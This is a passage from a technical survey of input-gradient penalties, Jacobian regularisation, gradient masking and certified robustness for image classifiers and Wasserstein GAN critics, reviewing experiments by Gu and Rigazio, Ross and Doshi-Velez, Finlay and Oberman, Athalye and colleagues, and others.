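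The loss gradient shrinks when the network is confident, which makes it an unreliable measure of sensitivity. With two classes and a lead of m for the correct one, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^−m), and its gradient is the gradient of m divided by 1 + e^m, with the sign reversed. Suppose the lead is 10 and falls with a slope of 100 in some direction. The loss gradient has a length of only 0.0045, but if the slope continues, the prediction flips at a distance of 0.1. Attacks that follow the loss gradient can fail at such a point, which is one form of gradient masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found this in an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A ten-step gradient attack failed on 0.25% of the images, but AutoAttack fooled the network on all of those. The loss gradient on those images had an average ℓ1 norm of 0.03, compared with about 3,000 on the images where the ten-step attack succeeded.

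The Jacobian of the scores avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the loss treats a confident prediction. Its Frobenius norm is never smaller than its spectral norm, so a small Frobenius norm limits how fast the scores can change in any direction at that image. With k classes, it is at most √k times the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm also measures the average effect of random noise. If η is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ per pixel, the scores change by about Jη, and the average squared length of that change is σ²‖J‖_F².

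Computing the whole Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or a thousand on ImageNet. A faster method draws a random unit vector v with one entry per class and computes the gradient of v · F(x) in a single pass. On average, the squared length of this gradient times the number of classes, k, equals ‖J‖_F². *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* develops an efficient implementation of this kind of penalty and reports wider classification margins and significant gains in robustness. Hein and Andriushchenko penalised the differences between the gradients of the class scores. Their guarantee depends on these differences throughout a ball around the input, but the penalty applies only at the training images.

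The Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the Jacobians of its layers, so a gradient penalty can also be applied to each layer separately. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian at an image is the weight matrix with the rows of inactive units set to zero, so the penalty is weight decay restricted to the units active for that image. This takes little computation but, like the product of layer norms, does not account for cancellation between layers.

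### Deep contractive networks

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, used the contractive penalty to defend classifiers against adversarial images. They had first trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial MNIST images back into the originals, and it corrected at least 90% of the errors, even on images made to fool a different network. But an attacker can treat the autoencoder and the classifier as one longer network. When Gu and Rigazio attacked this combination, they needed much smaller changes to the images than when they attacked the classifier alone. For one convolutional network, the average distortion fell from 0.095 to 0.038. They concluded that the whole network should be trained so that its output changes little around the training images.

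Ideally, they would have penalised the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to its input. They judged this too expensive and used the sum of the layers' Jacobian norms instead, with a separate strength λⱼ for each layer j:

ℓ(x) + Σⱼ λⱼ · ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖_F,

where hⱼ is the output of layer j and h₀ is the image. Each term depends only on one layer's weights and activations, so the calculation is the same as in a contractive autoencoder. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that this approximation need not find the best solution to the original problem and that it limits what the network can represent.

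Four networks were trained with the penalty until their accuracy was nearly the same as without it, then attacked with the method of Szegedy and colleagues. Two of the networks had two hidden layers of ReLU units, and a third had 400 hidden units from an autoencoder.

| Network | Test error, ordinary | Test error, penalty | Distortion, ordinary | Distortion, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
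| 200-200-10 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder, 400-10 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

The average distortion rose by between 8% and 27%, and the attack still succeeded on 100% of the examples. That success rate does not by itself show that the method failed, because the attack had no fixed budget and could keep enlarging the change until the prediction flipped. Gu and Rigazio regarded adversarial examples as unavoidable and wanted only to make the smallest ones more noticeable. By that standard the gain is modest, and it is smaller than the one Szegedy and colleagues got from heavy weight decay on a linear classifier. Their distortion more than doubled, but the test error also rose steeply.

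Gu and Rigazio define distortion as the mean squared change per pixel, without a square root. But their values are close to the roughly 0.06 that Szegedy and colleagues measured with a square root, so they probably took the root and left it out of the formula. If so, the ℓ2 length of the change for the 100-100-10 network grew from about 2.4 to 3.0. To save time, they used one setting per network to balance the size of the change against the attack's success, instead of searching for the best setting for each image. A more careful attack would probably find smaller changes, and it might not shrink all the figures equally.

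Gu and Rigazio also trained the 200-200-10 network with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and no penalty. Noise on the input alone gave a distortion of 0.095 and a test error of 1.8%. Adding noise to the hidden layers as well gave 0.099 and 2.0%, while the penalty gave 0.102 and 2.0%. Noise therefore achieved between half and four-fifths of the penalty's improvement in distortion over ordinary training, as we would expect from the σ²‖J‖_F² calculation. Gu and Rigazio mention the equivalence for very small noise, but they preferred the penalty because noise needs many passes over the data. Using both gave a distortion of 0.108 and a test error of 2.2%.

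### Transferred and direct attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, went back to double backpropagation with the cross-entropy loss. They tested it on MNIST, on SVHN converted to greyscale, and on notMNIST, a dataset of letters in many typefaces. All their networks had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 1,024 units. They compared four versions:

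- an undefended network;
- a network trained with the gradient penalty;
- an adversarially trained network, which saw one-step attacks with a budget of ε = 0.3;
- a distilled network, which learned from the softened predictions of an earlier copy of itself.

To measure accuracy, they used the fast gradient sign method and a targeted variant, which steps towards a chosen wrong class. They varied the perturbation budget ε and tested each network on adversarial examples made for it and for each of the other networks. They published the accuracies as curves over ε, not as a table.

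The penalty did best against transferred examples, which are made to fool a different network. On all three datasets, the penalised network kept significantly more accuracy on these examples than the undefended one. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used in its training, and the penalty generally did better at larger sizes. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the penalised network seemed vulnerable to examples made with its own gradients. Those examples also fooled all the other networks, including one on SVHN that combined the penalty with adversarial training. The combined network was the most robust against the other attacks on SVHN.

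These results do not fully support the paper's conclusion that the penalty increases robustness "as much or more than adversarial training". Transferred examples are a weak test, as Szegedy and colleagues' experiment with weight decay had already shown. Ross and Doshi-Velez also chose λ by accuracy on transferred examples, among the settings that kept at least 97% of ordinary accuracy. Both attacks in the accuracy tests took a single step, and the adversarially trained network had also been trained on single-step attacks.

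They did use stronger attacks in a small study with 11 people. One attack, JSMA, changes a few pixels at a time until the network predicts the target class. The other changes the image in many small steps towards a target class. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a large enough change turns one digit into another. The participants therefore looked at images that had fooled each network and named the most plausible digit.

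| Network | MNIST (JSMA), people chose the target | SVHN (iterated steps), people chose the target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 46.3% |

On MNIST, the adversarial images that fooled the penalised network more often looked like the wrong digit to people too. Ross and Doshi-Velez also tested the share of mistakes that people found unreasonable, and the differences between the undefended and penalised networks fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The study did not include adversarial training. It also used a different penalty from the accuracy tests, on the gradient of the cross-entropy between the predictions and a uniform distribution over the classes, which doesn't involve the correct label.

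### The gradient penalty for Wasserstein GANs

In the same year, Gulrajani and colleagues developed their replacement for weight clipping. Their critic D must be 1-Lipschitz, so its gradient must never be longer than 1. They could not check this at every possible image, so they added

λ · (‖∇D(x̂)‖₂ − 1)², with λ = 10,

to the critic's loss at randomly chosen points x̂. For each point, they draw a real image and a generated one and mix them in a random proportion, which places x̂ on the straight line between the two.

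Gulrajani and colleagues apply the penalty on lines between real and generated images because of a theorem about the best critic. The Wasserstein distance is based on the best matching of generated images with real ones, and the best critic's gradient has length exactly 1 along the line between two matched images. The best matching is unknown during training, so they pair images at random, and the theorem does not cover most of the resulting lines. They justify the choice by its results.

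The same property explains why the penalty is two-sided, pushing short gradients up as well as long ones down. A gradient of length 0.5 incurs a penalty of 2.5, although it is compatible with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The one-sided version, λ · max(0, ‖∇D(x̂)‖₂ − 1)², does not penalise it. Gulrajani and colleagues compared the two on 174 architectures and reported that the two-sided version had the better Inception score in 100 trials and the one-sided version in 77. These counts add up to 177 rather than 174, but the difference between the versions was not statistically significant.

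The penalty requires a critic without batch normalisation, because batch normalisation makes the score of one image depend on the others in its batch. The gradient for a single image then no longer describes the whole function. Gulrajani and colleagues left batch normalisation out and recommended layer normalisation, which treats each image separately.

These changes made training much more reliable. "Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" drew 200 architectures at random and trained each on small ImageNet images, once with the penalty and once as a standard GAN. Counting an Inception score above 5 as success, both methods succeeded on 42 architectures, and only the penalised one succeeded on another 147. The standard GAN never succeeded where the penalised one failed. The paper also trained a generator and critic with 101 layers each. For training a generator, it doesn't matter if the critic's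 slope exceeds 1 at points that training never samples.

### Large image models

Until recently, gradient penalties had a poor record as a defence on large images. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), by Finlay and Oberman, describes the earlier evidence as mixed and avoids the second backward pass by estimating the gradient's size from finite differences. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues kept double backpropagation and minimised

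0.8 · ℓ(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The division by σ = 0.225 accounts for the scaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Apart from the weights of 0.8 and 1.2, this is the linear estimate of the loss under the worst ℓ∞ attack of size ε. The weights make the penalty 1.5 times as strong relative to the loss, as if the budget were 6/255.

They applied it to a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier, already trained on ImageNet. For comparison, they trained the same network adversarially with three-step attacks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the attack used is AutoAttack.

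| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at the largest of these budgets, without training on attacked images. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The comparison at the two smaller budgets may slightly favour the penalty, since adversarial training used only the 4/255 budget.

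A training step with the penalty takes the equivalent of five passes through the network, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for three-step adversarial training. The measured times were 1.85, 0.75 and 2.94 seconds per batch, respectively. One-step adversarial training takes less computation than the three-step kind and is closely related to the penalty, because both rely on the gradient at the original image. But in a long training run it collapsed, and at one point the network was 52% accurate against the one-step attack and under 10% accurate against a 100-step attack. Training with the penalty showed no such collapse.

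Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the poor earlier results mainly to ReLU. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, two similar functions without a kink, and trained all three versions the same way. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the attack again at 4/255.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
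|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Smooth activations added at least 23 points to robust accuracy under the penalty, but less than two under adversarial training. The likely reason is that a ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so the derivative of that slope is zero wherever it exists. The second backward pass therefore captures how the input gradient changes with the size of the weights, but not how it jumps when a unit switches on or off. These jumps do not always prevent training, since Gulrajani and colleagues had trained ReLU critics without trouble. The ReLU classifier failed at the penalty strength that suited the smooth networks. It might have trained properly under a weaker penalty, but with less robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training could collapse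 even with smooth activations unless it used an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate.

Small gradients can make an attack fail even when the network isn't robust, so they checked whether the robustness was genuine. AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients. Doubling the number of steps in its other attacks increased their success by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks increased it by 0.08. Examples transferred from the adversarially trained network worked less well than direct attacks, which is normal when gradients are informative. This is much better evidence than the 2017 experiments provided, but it still shows robustness only empirically.

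On CIFAR-10, a smaller network with the penalty reached 39.6% accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255, and the adversarially trained version reached 42.1%. The penalised network was about eight points more accurate on clean images. Both AutoAttack scores were far below the 59.5% that the best adversarially trained networks had reached by the time of Liang and Huang's 2021 study, so this comparison used a weak baseline.

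In robust networks, the gradient tends to be large along the edges of objects, whereas in ordinary networks it is larger in flat areas. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges in each image, using a measure that ignores the size of the gradients. Its accuracy at 4/255 was 35.0%, compared with zero for ordinary training. Scaling down the scores does not reduce this penalty, so the network must have changed in some other way.

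They also examined why a gap to adversarial training remained. On clean images, the two Swin Transformers had the same average ℓ2 gradient length, 0.31. Along the path from a clean image to an attacked one, the gradient grew in both networks, but faster in the one trained with the penalty. Applying the penalty to attacked images instead removed the difference in accuracy. After one further epoch of this training, starting from the adversarially trained network, accuracy at 4/255 was 56.49%, slightly above the 56.12% of adversarial training alone. But this version has to search for an attack at every step, which adds back the computation that the penalty on clean images had avoided.

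## Why does a small gradient at the data not rule out adversarial examples?

A gradient penalty lowers the average size of the gradient at the training images, but a certificate for a new image needs an upper limit on the gradient throughout the ball around that image. The average can be small while a few gradients are large. The gradient can also be small at the training images but large at new ones, or small at an image but large a short distance away.

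### What the average leaves out

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, by Finlay and Oberman, reports the mean and largest gradient norms over test images for several CIFAR-10 networks. These are ℓ2 norms of the gradient of the correct class's lead.

| Training | Mean gradient | Largest gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 122.34 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 0.63 | 11.96 |
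| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.58 | 4.43 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.40 | 2.52 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 0.35 | 1.33 |

In the ordinary network, the largest gradient at any image is 40 times the mean. The network trained adversarially at 2/255 and the one trained with the weaker penalty have almost the same mean gradient, but their largest gradients differ by a factor of 2.7. In these experiments the penalty reduced the largest gradients as well as the mean, although its formula only requires the mean to fall.

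One backward pass gives the gradient at any new image, so any difference between gradients at training images and new ones is easy to check. Backward passes cannot check the whole ball around an image, because it contains infinitely many points.

### Flat at the image, steep beside it

A function of a single number x is enough to show the problem:

f(x) = 100 · ReLU(x − 0.05) − 100 · ReLU(x − 0.06).

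Suppose a classifier changes its answer when f exceeds 0.5, and the training example is at x = 0. Both units are off there, so f and its gradient are zero. f stays at zero until x = 0.05, then rises with a slope of 100 until it levels off at 1 at x = 0.06. It crosses 0.5 at x = 0.055, so any perturbation budget larger than 0.055 allows an adversarial example.

The penalty at x = 0 is zero for every value of λ, so it does not push the function to change during training. Under the linear estimate behind the penalty, f stays constant however far x moves. The true Lipschitz constant of 100 gives a valid certified radius of 0.5/100 = 0.005, but this is 11 times smaller than the distance to the threshold.

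The line 10x crosses the threshold at x = 0.05, so it is about as robust at x = 0 as the step. Yet its squared gradient there is 100, while the step's is 0. Averaged over the interval from 0 to 0.1, the squared gradient is still 100 for the line but 1,000 for the step, because the step's slope is 100 on a tenth of the interval. A penalty of the same form could therefore be large for the step if training evaluated the penalty across that interval. On images, training would have to find the steep region among thousands of directions.

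### Small loss gradients through overconfidence

A penalty on the gradient of the loss can also fall while the function gets steeper. Take a classifier with two classes and a score of 4x, where a positive score means the correct class. Its logistic loss is ln(1 + e^−4x), and at x = 1 the gradient of that loss has size

4 / (1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.07.

Multiplying the score by 10 gives 40x. The gradient of the loss at x = 1 is now 40 / (1 + e⁴⁰), or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. The decision boundary is still at x = 0, so an attacker still has to move the input by 1. The score is ten times as steep, but the loss and the penalty have fallen almost to zero.

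Training does not always do this. For a score wx with positive w and x, the loss gradient grows with w until wx is about 1.28, then shrinks. At x = 0.01, raising w from 4 to 40 increases the gradient from about 2 to about 16. The penalty therefore discourages overconfidence on examples close to the boundary but encourages it on those far away.

Penalising the gradient of the score avoids this loophole, because that gradient rises from 4 to 40. But training can lower the penalty by shrinking the score to 0.4x, which does not move the boundary either.

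The tiny gradient can also make an attack fail. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient, so in principle it works even when the gradient is as small as 10⁻¹⁶. But software may compute the gradient as 40 · (1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. At x = 1, p differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so standard double precision rounds it to 1. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, which gives the attack no direction. An attack on the score itself uses a slope of 40 and succeeds at the same distance as before.

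### Gradient masking

Researchers call this failure gradient masking. Adversarial examples exist, but the network's gradients do not lead an attack to them. The gradients may be zero, point in an unhelpful direction or be too noisy to use. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that defences that depend on masking exploit weaknesses in some attacks instead of eliminating adversarial examples. It also treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes to measure it directly, much as validation accuracy measures overfitting.

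Masking matters most for evaluation, because an attack that fails to find the right direction produces the same accuracy figure as one that fails because no adversarial example exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018. The papers all claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network, but none proved it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets set in the original papers.

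One of the defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a list of zeros and ones, like the filled part of a thermometer. Small changes to a pixel usually leave the list unchanged, so ordinary gradients are useless to an attacker. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its designers' own attack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues attacked it with a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real encoding on the forward pass and a smooth substitute on the backward pass. The substitute gradient is only approximately right, but it is good enough over many steps. Accuracy fell to 30%, lower than that of an adversarially trained network without the encoding.

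They list five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- one-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps;
- attacks that do not use the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks that do;
- attacks with an unlimited budget succeed on fewer than 100% of images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget does not increase the success rate.

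The original evaluation of thermometer encoding already contained such a sign. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under direct attack.

Passing all five checks does not rule out masking. Athalye and colleagues warn that the checks may not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test. It examines defences that inject random noise into the network, whose apparent robustness often comes mainly from masking.

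None of the nine ICLR defences was an input-gradient penalty, so these attacks are not evidence that such penalties fail. Testing a network trained with a loss-gradient penalty still takes extra care, because the penalty shrinks the gradient that many attacks follow. But Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalised network was more vulnerable to adversarial examples made with its own gradients than to transferred ones, the opposite of the usual sign of gradient masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later found no sign of masking in their penalised Swin Transformer either.

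### Sampling the gradient inside the ball

If one gradient at the image is not enough, an obvious remedy is to measure many gradients around it. CLEVER, the score introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, does this in four steps for each image and rival class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in a ball around the image and record the largest gradient of the difference between the two class scores.
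2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 points.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This distribution has an upper end point, which serves as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the lead of the predicted class by this estimate, and cap the result at the radius of the ball.

For nearly all the images, a goodness-of-fit test did not reject the Weibull distribution. This supports extrapolating from the sampled points, but the test cannot detect a steep region that no sample reached.

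Random sampling can easily miss such regions in many dimensions. Suppose a network for 32 × 32 colour images is flat around an image until the image has moved 0.5 in one particular direction, and steep beyond that. CLEVER's experiments sampled from a ball of radius 5. A random point in this ball has only about a 1.4 in 100 million chance of lying that far along the given direction, because a random change is spread over 3,072 dimensions. All 512,000 samples together would have less than a 1% chance of reaching the steep region, but an attacker can move directly towards it.

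In CLEVER's own experiments, its score sometimes overestimated robustness. A true lower bound for an image cannot exceed the size of a successful attack on that image, but for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, the score exceeded the attack's ℓ2 length on 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. The paper notes that these differences were fairly small, and for two other ImageNet networks the share was at most 4%. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score for the easiest target class was 0.599, while the attack needed an average change of 0.262.

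*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how to make the error arbitrarily large. It places a staircase function in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The function rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 evenly spaced levels, which hardly affects the predictions. The staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point almost never falls exactly on a jump. CLEVER would therefore record a zero gradient at every point it samples and rate the network as extremely robust.

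A staircase is not Lipschitz, so CLEVER's theory does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which makes the function Lipschitz, and narrowed the ramps until sampling was unlikely to hit one. For an image with 3,072 pixels, CLEVER draws about 1.6 billion pixel values across 512,000 samples, so each ramp would have to take up less than about a billionth of its step for most runs to miss them all. The counterexample still holds in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, ramps that narrow turn back into jumps. Goodfellow makes the related objection that rounding makes every function on a computer either constant or discontinuous. A unit can also saturate until its gradient rounds to zero, and CLEVER does not detect this.

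Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who developed CLEVER, replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that it uses the scores before they become probabilities, which avoids saturation in the final layer, and that sampling around the image is likely to escape a small region of masked gradients. They intended the CLEVER score for designers who know how their network works and can use BPDA to handle a staircase function. They tested the score on an ImageNet network with two transformations that mask gradients, reducing each colour to 3 bits and JPEG compression. Neither transformation inflated the average score, which for the most likely wrong class was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with JPEG.

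In their reply, Weng and colleagues answer the objection only for masking that the designer knows about. Goodfellow had already allowed that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates if the user recognised the problem and removed the staircase. He was concerned about masking that nobody has noticed, and they offer no test for it. They also do not answer his more basic point that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", which applies even to networks without masking.

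### The case for penalties: gradient plus curvature

A gradient at a single point can give a guarantee if something limits how fast the gradient changes. Let m be the margin, g the ℓ2 length of its gradient at the image, and C an upper limit on the curvature, meaning the rate at which the slope can steepen. Moving the image by a distance r can then reduce the margin by at most gr + Cr²/2. Setting this equal to m and solving for r gives the certified radius

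r = (−g + √(g² + 2Cm)) / C.

With m = 1 and g = 2, the radius is 0.29 if C = 10 but only 0.04 if C = 1,000. As C approaches zero, the radius approaches m/g = 0.5, the value from the linear estimate. A small gradient helps, but guaranteeing a large radius also requires a small limit on the curvature.

Weng and colleagues proved a bound of this form using the largest curvature inside the ball, and Finlay and Oberman proved one using the largest curvature over all inputs. Finlay and Oberman also restated the margin certificate for a suitable loss, with L as the loss's Lipschitz constant. Both of their bounds are proven, but two of the quantities in them are hard to obtain.

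| Quantity | Needed for | How Finlay and Oberman obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at the image | Both bounds | Direct calculation |
| Gradient at the image | Curvature bound | Direct calculation |
| L, the largest gradient over all inputs | Lipschitz bound | Estimate: largest value found on test images |
| C, the largest curvature over all inputs | Curvature bound | Estimate: largest value found on test images |

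The largest value on a sample cannot exceed the true maximum, so these estimates err towards radii that are too large. Finlay and Oberman checked the results against attacks. On CIFAR-10, no attack succeeded within the computed radius. On ImageNet, attacks succeeded within it on about 9% of the images, which they took as a sign that L and C needed better estimates.

A later version of the paper uses a different term, ω(ε), to allow for what the gradient at the image misses within a distance ε. It lists a "certified" error of 33% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 for the CIFAR-10 network with the stronger penalty. Randomised smoothing, which certifies predictions averaged over random noise, gave a certified error of 47% for a network trained with the same penalty. The 33% figure depends on an estimate of ω, so it is not a proven guarantee.

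Plain ReLU networks have no finite curvature bound C because their slope jumps where a unit switches on, so the gradient can change by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance. Finlay and Oberman replaced the kink with a smooth curve between −½ and ½ and left the rest of the ReLU unchanged. With this change, the earlier step function, ReLU(100x − 5) − ReLU(100x − 6), has a maximum curvature of 15,000. Its gradient at x = 0 is still zero, and it still crosses 0.5 at x = 0.055. With the true C, the formula gives a certified radius of 0.008. Estimating C from the curvature at x = 0 alone, which is zero, would give an infinite radius.

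For the smooth network trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 penalty at λ = 0.1, the curvature bound gave an average radius of 0.17 and the Lipschitz bound gave 0.13. The attacks needed an average distance of 0.59. Smoothing raised the error on unchanged images from 8.0% to 11.7% and nearly doubled the training time. On ImageNet, the curvature bound gave 0.075 and the Lipschitz bound gave 0.092, so adding curvature did not always help.

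The strongest argument for the penalties is that the networks they produce seem to have few hidden steep regions. Finlay and Oberman found that the penalty reduced the estimates of both L and C by one to two orders of magnitude, although it acts only on the gradients at training images. To guard against gradient masking, they attacked 1,000 images with four methods and kept the most successful attack on each. One was a standard multi-step gradient attack. The other three work well against masked gradients, including the Boundary attack, which needs only the network's decisions.

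The table gives their error rates on CIFAR-10 in per cent, for ReLU networks under ℓ∞ attacks. Lower is better.

| Training | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.36 | 70.82 | 98.94 | 2.1 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 6.45 | 24.92 | 70.41 | 5.2 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.02 | 18.47 | 58.69 | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 16.33 | 22.86 | 46.02 | 12.1 hours |

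Finlay and Oberman describe the penalty as competitive with adversarial training. This is fair at 2/255, where the stronger penalty has the lower error, but at 8/255 its error is almost 13 points higher. Under ℓ2 attacks, the strongest penalty did slightly better than adversarial training: the average distance to the nearest adversarial example found was 0.81, compared with 0.74. But the adversarially trained network was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and it made fewer errors on clean images. On ImageNet, the penalty reduced the top-5 error at 2/255 from 90.2% to 52.8%, but at 8/255 the error was still 95.9%. Finlay and Oberman did not adversarially train a network on ImageNet for comparison.

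Masking is an unlikely explanation for gains that survive this range of attacks. The results also show that a penalty can work on ReLU networks, even though the curvature bound doesn't apply to them. One possible reason is that Finlay and Oberman estimated the gradient by comparing the loss at the image with the loss a distance of 0.01 away along the gradient. This comparison can detect some units that switch on within that distance, which an exact derivative at the image cannot. It would still miss the step in the example, where the gradient is zero and so gives no direction for the comparison.

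### Unsampled regions in GAN training

The same problem arises in training image generators, even with no attacker. The theory behind the Wasserstein GAN requires the critic to be Lipschitz everywhere, but the gradient penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues penalises the critic's gradient only at random points between real and generated images. Wei, Gong and colleagues (2018) objected in *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that no finite number of training steps can cover the whole space. Early in training, the generated images are far from the real ones, so most of the sampled points are far from them too. The critic can then be arbitrarily steep around the real images until the generator gets close to them, which may never happen.

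"Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" kept the gradient penalty and added a term that compares pairs of points near each real image. The initial version added Gaussian noise to the image, which made the generated images blurry. The final version passes the same image through the critic twice, with dropout switching off different hidden units each time, and penalises the difference between the two outputs. On CIFAR-10, the Inception score rose from 7.86 to 8.12 when training without class labels and from 8.42 to 8.81 when training with them.

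This improves coverage where it matters most for training the generator, but it does not make the critic provably Lipschitz. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they check the condition at only a sparse, finite set of points. Their default settings use 64 real images in each of five million critic updates, or 320 million checks. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and allowing only two values for each gives 2³⁰⁷² possible inputs. Dropout also changes the hidden units, not the image, so each check compares two outputs without measuring the distance between the inputs that would produce them.

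In *Point Cloud GAN*, Li, Zaheer and colleagues (2018) trained a generator of three-dimensional shapes by combining an upper and a lower estimate of the Wasserstein distance. They needed a guarantee that the critic was Lipschitz, because the lower estimate is otherwise not valid, even up to a constant factor. They noted that gradient penalties and similar methods had performed better than clipping in practice but did not ensure this condition. They therefore kept weight clipping, the only one of these methods that guarantees it, and used it alongside the other method.

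In their experiments, Li and colleagues combined clipping with a limit on the average squared size of the critic's scores rather than with the gradient penalty, although their argument covers both. They recommended a large clipping interval to keep the guarantee from clipping while avoiding the numerical problems of tight limits. The guaranteed Lipschitz constant is then very large. With a clipping limit of 1, the bound for the four-layer critic in the earlier example would be about 15 billion. This is not a problem for a Wasserstein GAN, but a classifier with that bound and a margin of 10 would have a certified ℓ2 radius of less than a billionth.

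## What had to be added before these methods gave certificates?

Gradient penalties give no upper bound on a network's sensitivity around an image, and limits on weights usually give a bound too large to certify anything. To obtain certificates, researchers first calculated usable bounds for small networks, then put the bound and the margin into the training loss. They also redesigned the layers so that a small bound would restrict the network less.

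### A gradient bound for the whole ball

Hein and Andriushchenko's 2017 guarantee covers any classifier with continuous derivatives, but using it requires an upper limit on the size of the gradient of each difference between class scores throughout a ball around the image. They derived such a limit for networks with one hidden layer and for kernel methods, which add up bell-shaped functions centred on the training images.

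For the network, the calculation depends on how far each hidden unit's input can move. Moving the image by at most R changes the input of a unit with weight vector u by at most R‖u‖₂. The experiments used a smooth version of ReLU whose slope at input z is 1/(1 + e^(−10z)). Suppose ‖u‖₂ = 1 and the unit's input is −1 at the image. Within a ball of radius 0.5 around the image, the input is at most −0.5 and the slope is below 0.007, so the unit adds little to the gradient. If the radius is 1.5, the slope can reach 0.993. A bound based on the product of layer norms uses the steepest possible slope in both cases.

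The squared gradient of a score difference is a sum over pairs of hidden units. Each term is the product of the two units' slopes and a number fixed by the weights. Hein and Andriushchenko use the highest possible slopes in the positive terms and the lowest in the negative ones. There may be no single image in the ball that produces all these slopes at once, so the result can be too high, but it is never too low. With more hidden layers, the calculation would have to treat almost every path through the network separately.

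They also proposed a penalty, cross-Lipschitz regularisation, which averages the squared gradient differences over n training images and all pairs of the K classes:

Ω = (1/nK²) · Σᵢ Σ_l,m ‖∇F_l(xᵢ) − ∇F_m(xᵢ)‖₂².

Adding the same function to every score changes neither the penalty nor the decisions, so the penalty doesn't discourage changes that all the scores share. But it covers only the training images. The guarantee comes from the separate calculation after training, which works equally well on a network trained with weight decay or dropout.

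The penalty improved the guarantees on MNIST at a similar or lower test error, but did not significantly improve them on CIFAR-10. Hein and Andriushchenko also trained a 32-layer residual network with the penalty, and the attack needed changes two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout. They had no guarantee for that network, so the evidence for its robustness was only empirical.

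### Training against an upper bound

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, made the upper bound itself part of training. Their method applies to networks with one hidden layer and to ℓ∞ attacks, so it doesn't lose a factor of √d by converting from ℓ2. For each pair of classes, it bounds how much an attacker can raise the rival's lead:

1. With a budget of ε, the lead can rise by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient inside the ball.
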